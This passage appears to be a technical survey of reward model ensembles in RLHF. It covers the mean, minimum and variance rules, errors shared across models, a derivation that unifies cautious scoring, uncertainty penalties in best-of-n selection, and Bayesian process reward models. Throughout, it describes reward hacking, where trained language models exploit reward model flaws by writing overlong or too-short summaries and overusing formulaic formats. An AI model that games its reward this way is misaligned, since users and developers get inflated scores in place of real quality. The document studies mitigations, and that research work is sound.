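Developers use the scores in two main ways. In best-of-n selection, the language model writes n answers and a program returns the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, training changes the language model itself so that it produces high-scoring answers more often. This training usually includes a penalty for moving away from the model's starting behaviour, and maximises

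(average score) − β · (KL divergence from the starting model)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. The best policy under this objective multiplies the starting probability of each answer by exp(r/β) and rescales. Suppose a model gives an odd answer 1% of the time, and a flaw in the reward model makes that answer score 1 point more than the usual one. With β = 1, training raises its frequency to only 2.7%. With β = 0.1, the model gives the odd answer 99.6% of the time.

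With a weak penalty, the reward model's score keeps rising during training, but the real quality of the answers rises and then falls. Researchers call this overoptimisation, or reward hacking. A strong penalty prevents it but also limits real improvements, because it applies whether or not the reward model is reliable for a given answer.

### Three rules for combining reward models

Several reward models can play the part of a sample from the reward distribution. If training simply maximised expected reward under that sample, only the average score would matter. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared averaging with two more cautious rules:

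- **Mean:** the average score across the models.
- **Minimum:** the lowest score that any model gives.
- **Mean minus variance:** the average score minus λ times the variance of the scores.

Suppose eight of ten reward models score an answer at 1 and the other two score it at −1. The mean is 0.6, the minimum is −1, and the variance is 0.64. With λ = 0.5, the third rule gives 0.28. If all ten models score a second answer at 0.3, the mean rule picks the first answer and the two cautious rules pick the second.

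Coste and colleagues tested the rules in a simulation where a reward model with 7 billion parameters stood in for human judgement. This "gold" model labelled pairs of answers, and the researchers trained much smaller reward models on its labels. In some runs they flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among human raters. Each ensemble had five models trained on the same data, differing only in their random seeds.

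In best-of-n selection with up to 12,500 answers per prompt, the mean, minimum and variance rules all improved the final gold score compared with an average single reward model, by about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. Only the mean rule showed overoptimisation, and only with noisy labels, because one reward model that greatly overrates an answer can raise the average.

In reinforcement learning, the two cautious rules alone reduced overoptimisation but did not eliminate it. Adding a small penalty (β = 0.01) stopped it without a notable loss of performance. Stopping overoptimisation with a single reward model required a penalty 20 times as strong, which lowered performance significantly.

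Results with human raters may be worse than these. An ensemble has a good chance of correcting random label flips, because each model may fit the noise differently. But human raters can also make systematic errors, such as favouring long answers, and every model trained on their labels may learn these.

### Errors that every model shares

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained reward models for three tasks: summarising Reddit posts, answering as a helpful assistant, and writing summaries consistent with a news article. The first two tasks used human preference data. At each of three sizes, up to 3 billion parameters, they pretrained five language models from scratch, changing only the random seed, and fine-tuned each one five times for each task. This gave them 25 reward models per task and size.

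The reward models had similar accuracy on ordinary test data. On the Reddit task, the largest models agreed with human preferences 71.4% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points. But when two models with different pretraining each picked the best of 16 answers, they disagreed more than half the time on both the Reddit and assistant tasks. Reinforcement learning increased the disagreement, especially when the penalty for departing from the starting behaviour was weak.

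Ensembles of five reward models did better than single models, and ensembles whose members differed in pretraining did better than those whose members differed only in fine-tuning. Using the lowest score in the ensemble worked worse than the other rules for combining scores. Even the best ensembles did not eliminate reward hacking. Language models trained for factual consistency wrote summaries that were too short, those trained for summary quality wrote summaries that were too long, and the one trained as an assistant overused formulaic answer formats. All the reward models in the ensemble had similar error patterns, so no rule for combining their scores could correct these errors.

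A larger ensemble doesn't remove the error its models share. Suppose each model's error is the sum of a shared part, with a standard deviation of 1, and an individual part, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The average of five models then has an error with a standard deviation of about 1.02, but the models typically differ from that average by only about 0.5, because their spread measures only the individual part. With a thousand models, the average's error still has a standard deviation of about 1. Varying the pretraining helps because it turns some of the shared error into individual error.

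This is a concern for ensembles that save compute by sharing most of their parameters. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) attached three scoring heads to one network and obtained gold scores similar to those of three separate reward models. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes other variants, including ensembles of small add-on modules and single models made by averaging the parameters of several. An averaged model gives only one score, so it has no spread. Heads on the same network do have a spread, but they share the network's pretraining, and Eisenstein and colleagues found that differences in pretraining were the most useful source of diversity.

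The scores also need a common zero, as the candidate rewards did in Lavaland. The preference formula depends only on differences in score, so adding a constant to all of one reward model's scores for a prompt doesn't change its predictions. The constant can change which answer the minimum and variance rules favour, but not which answer has the higher mean. Eisenstein and colleagues add a small term to the training objective that pulls the two scores in each pair towards a sum of zero.

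That term does not put different reward models on the same scale. Models fitted to the same comparisons should have similar scales, because a larger gap in scores means a more confident prediction. But designers may want to combine models from different sources. If one model's scores are ten times as spread out as the others', it will set the minimum for most answers it scores below zero and for few of those it scores above zero.

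### One formula behind the three rules

Designers have had to choose among these rules, and set λ, largely by trial and error. In the theoretical paper *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (June 2026), Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues derive the rules from a common formula. They replace the single score with a probability distribution over scores and give two ways to turn that distribution into a number for training, one that rewards uncertainty and one that penalises it.

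The first derivation treats an answer with score r as having a probability exp(r/β) of being "optimal", after shifting the scores so that the highest possible one is zero. Averaging this probability over the uncertain score, and applying Bayes' rule with the starting model as the prior, gives the usual best policy with r replaced by

β log E[exp(r/β)]

This value is never below the mean reward. The exponential function curves upwards, so a chance of a high score adds more than an equal chance of a low score takes away. Hahami and colleagues call using this value the Bayesian-optimal use of an uncertain reward model under their assumption about optimality. Averaging the training objective over the reward distribution would instead give the mean reward, so the bonus for uncertainty comes from averaging exp(r/β) rather than r.

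The second derivation imagines an adversary who can replace the distribution p with a worse one, Q, but pays a price for moving away from p. The value of an answer is the lowest that the adversary can make

E_Q[r] + β · KL(Q ‖ p)

The adversary does best by multiplying the probability of each score by exp(−r/β) and rescaling. Substituting this back in gives

−β log E[exp(−r/β)]

which is never above the mean. In the example with ten models, the adversary at β = 1 raises the weight of the two low scores from 20% to 65%. The average score falls to −0.30, and the price the adversary pays brings the value back up to 0.18. The results for three values of β are as follows:

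| β | Optimistic value | Cautious value | Mean minus variance/(2β) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| 1 | 0.81 | 0.18 | 0.28 |
| 0.1 | 0.98 | −0.84 | −2.6 |

The cautious value approaches the mean of 0.6 as β grows and the minimum of −1 as β shrinks, because a smaller β lowers the adversary's penalty for changing the distribution. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the cautious value is exactly the mean minus the variance divided by 2β, which is the variance rule with λ = 1/(2β). The second answer, which all ten models scored at 0.3, has a lower mean than the first, but the exact formula gives it a higher cautious value whenever β is below about 1.35.

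The last row shows that the variance rule can fail badly when the scores aren't close to normally distributed. Its value of −2.6 is far below the lowest score any model gave. If all ten models scored another answer at −2, the rule would favor that answer, even though every model scores the first one higher. This can't happen with the exact formula, because raising any model's score always raises the result.

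Hahami and colleagues still recommend the variance rule as a default, since a small ensemble gives a poor estimate of anything beyond the mean and variance. Even the variance estimate has a typical error of about 71% with five models. Their estimator divides by one less than the number of models, which would change −2.6 to −2.96.

Hahami and colleagues' formula, λ = 1/(2β), also removes the need to choose λ separately, but the value it gives may be impractical. When Coste and colleagues trained with β = 0.01, the formula would have given a λ of 50, a hundred times the 0.5 that they found best for best-of-n selection. With a λ of 50, a variance of 0.1 in an ensemble's scores would subtract 5 points. Hahami and colleagues allow designers to use a different β for the adversary, and suggest that a hand-tuned λ may make up for badly calibrated uncertainty. They report no experiments, so it is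 unclear whether the formula gives a good default in practice.

### Caution in best-of-n selection

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, avoid the extra computation of an ensemble by penalising unfamiliar answers. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal activations on typical answers from the language model. The predictions tend to be worse on unusual answers, so they subtract a multiple of the prediction error from the score. The penalty measures how unfamiliar an answer is to a single network, not how much several reward models disagree about it.

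They tested the method with a language model of 3 billion parameters, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, choosing among up to 512 answers. The small network learned only from answers to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. MATH-500 contains harder mathematics, and BIG-Bench Hard covers other kinds of reasoning. The percentages of correct answers were as follows, with the best result at any number of answers first and the result at 512 second:

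| Test | Reward model alone | Reward model with caution | Caution alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3, 71.5 | 82.6, 81.1 | 81.3, 80.3 |
| MATH-500 | 11.5, 8.5 | 12.3, 10.1 | 13.6, 11.9 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 17.3, 1.7 | 18.5, 11.0 | 22.9, 22.1 |

On GSM8K, caution prevented most of the fall in accuracy. The paper's headline improvement of 15.5% compares the best result with caution to the reward model's result at 512 answers. When both use 512 answers, the gain is 9.6 points, or about 13%.

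On the other two tests, ignoring the reward model worked better than combining it with the penalty, so these results are harder to count as a success for cautious reward estimates. On BIG-Bench Hard, the combination's score at 512 was still 7.5 points below its best. The reward model was apparently so misleading there that no moderate penalty could make up for it.

Some of the gain on GSM8K also comes from formatting. The prompt specified a format for the final number, and many answers that the reward model scored highly were long and didn't follow it. Yu and colleagues note that most answers to the easier problems contain the right number, so a method that filters out badly formatted answers will score better even if it can't detect good reasoning.

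Too strong a penalty on unfamiliar answers may also discard correct but unusual ones. When Yu and colleagues varied the penalty's share of the final score, accuracy at 512 answers rose from 71.2% with no penalty to 81.0% with a share of 0.8, then fell to 79.8% when only the penalty counted. The drop is small on these problems, where a typical answer is often correct, but it might be larger on tasks where the best answers are rare.

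The versions of the small network that predicted the activations most accurately reached only 78% to 80% at 512 answers, compared with 81% to 82% for simpler versions, because they also predicted well on unusual answers. The prediction error is therefore a useful warning sign, but not a probability that the score is wrong. The paper's proof that caution helps assumes that the reward model is exactly right about familiar features and wrong only about unfamiliar ones, so it doesn't cover a reward model that overrates long answers in general.

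### Scoring the steps of a solution

A process reward model scores each step of a solution by estimating the probability that the language model will reach a correct answer from there. Qiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*, argue that these estimates go wrong because the training data may be insufficient or may come from a stronger language model than the one being scored. If a strong model correctly finishes a half-solved problem 80% of the time and a weak one only 40%, a score learned from the strong model will be far too high for the weak one.

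BayesianPRM uses 20 scoring heads on one network and adds a different fixed random network to each head to keep them diverse. Another network estimates which heads are most reliable for each problem. The method then multiplies each head's weight by exp(−r/β), where r is the head's score, as the adversary did in the derivation by Hahami and colleagues, and takes the weighted average of the scores. Suppose two equally reliable heads give scores of 0.8 and 0.9. With β = 0.05, the value used in the experiments, the lower score receives 88% of the weight and the result is 0.81 instead of the plain average of 0.85.

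The researchers tested this on four benchmarks of questions about images, using a model with 8 billion parameters that wrote 16 answers to each question. The average accuracy was as follows:

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| One answer, no selection | 51.8% |
| Most common of 16 answers | 54.3% |
| Standard process reward model | 55.0% |
| Plain average of the 20 heads | 55.4% |
| BayesianPRM without the shift to lower scores | 55.7% |
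| BayesianPRM | 56.5% |

The shift towards lower scores therefore added about 0.8 points. The effect was positive on all four benchmarks, but it is uncertain because BayesianPRM's results on individual benchmarks varied by 0.5 to 1.1 points between training seeds. The evidence that the scores became more accurate is stronger. Overestimation, measured as the average squared error counting only scores that were too high, fell by 24% compared with the standard model.

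Too much caution again reduced accuracy. Qiao and colleagues found that performance fell when β was much smaller or larger than 0.05, and that a weaker shift worked better for one of the benchmarks. A designer would therefore need some trusted answers from each kind of task to set β well.

Because the method takes a weighted average of the heads' scores, its estimate can't be lower than the lowest score. If every head learned from the strong model's results and gives a score between 0.75 and 0.85, no β can bring the estimate down to the weak model's 0.4. Disagreement between the heads allows the method to lower its estimate, but it doesn't show how much stronger the strong model was.

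### Sending uncertain answers to a judge

Under the cautious rules, a system acts on its uncertainty without resolving it. It could instead ask for help. According to Hahami and colleagues, Xu and colleagues (2026) use a reward model's uncertainty to decide which cases to send to a stronger language model judge.

The example with ten models shows how much consulting a judge might help. Suppose the models' scores reflect the real probabilities, so the disputed answer has an 80% chance of being worth 1 and a 20% chance of being worth −1. The safe alternative is worth 0.3. The mean rule chooses the disputed answer, which is worth 0.6 on average, and a cautious rule gets 0.3. With a judge who is always right, the system would use the disputed answer when it is good and the alternative when it is not, and would average 0.86. If the judge is wrong 10% of the time, the average is still about 0.78.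 Consulting this less accurate judge is worthwhile if the consultation itself lowers the value by less than about 0.18 per case.

The system saves effort by consulting the judge only when the reward models disagree, but it therefore misses errors they share. If all ten models overrate a long answer, they give it similar scores and the system doesn't send it to the judge. The judge may also make the same mistake, since Kim, Garg and colleagues found correlated errors in language models. Sending the judge a small random sample of the answers on which the models agree could reveal shared errors that the judge does not make.

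### Does disagreement predict error?

Both the cautious rules and the judge depend on reward models disagreeing more when their average is wrong. The evidence for this is mostly indirect. In experiments by Eisenstein and colleagues, disagreement grew during training, when the language model moves towards answers unlike those in the preference data. But the experiments also produced bad answers that every reward model scored highly. Hahami and colleagues say that the variance is useful only if it tracks the model's real uncertainty, and warn that the usual training method damages calibration because it gives slight and strong preferences the same label.

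Final performance can improve even if the spread among reward models carries no information about their errors, because averaging several models makes the score less noisy. In the simulation by Coste and colleagues, averaging alone accounted for much of the gain with clean labels. Part of BayesianPRM's improvement in accuracy likewise came from lowering scores that were too high on average. A direct test would compare the spread with the size of the error on each answer, using human judgements not used in training. It would have to repeat the comparison after optimisation, because a measure that works on ordinary answers may fail on answers that training has selected for high scores.

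### Which of the four properties carry over

Informativeness has the clearest counterpart: if every reward model scores one answer above another, the combined score should also be higher for that answer. The mean, the minimum and the exact cautious formula all meet this condition. The variance rule may not, as the example with scores of −2 showed. The weighted average in BayesianPRM can also break it slightly. With two equally reliable heads and β = 0.05, an answer with scores of 0.8 and 0.9 gets 0.812. An answer with scores of 0.801 and 1 gets only 0.805, although both heads prefer it, because the score of 1 loses almost all its weight.

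Balance has only a loose counterpart here. The mean weights every reward model equally, so a flaw shared by several models is counted several times. In the example with ten models, the 80% weight on the high score may reflect only how many similar models the designers trained. The minimum doesn't depend on how many models give the same score, but it lets a single low score rule out an answer, and it requires the models' scores to be on comparable scales.

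These ensembles aren't designed to include feature-wise combinations or intermediate trade-offs. Their members differ because of random seeds, and those differences may not cover the ways the preference data could be wrong. If raters overvalue length, the ensemble would need a reward model that values accuracy as much as the raters do but length less. Without one, the intended reward lies outside the support, and taking the minimum over the models can't add it.

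The experiments also don't test the situation Krasheninnikov and colleagues studied, because each ensemble learned from a single source of labels. A closer test would train one reward model on what users say they want and another on the answers they choose, then build rewards that combine features of both. Researchers could then check whether a language model trained cautiously on this wider set of rewards gives better answers than one trained on only the original two, and how many useful answers it gives up.
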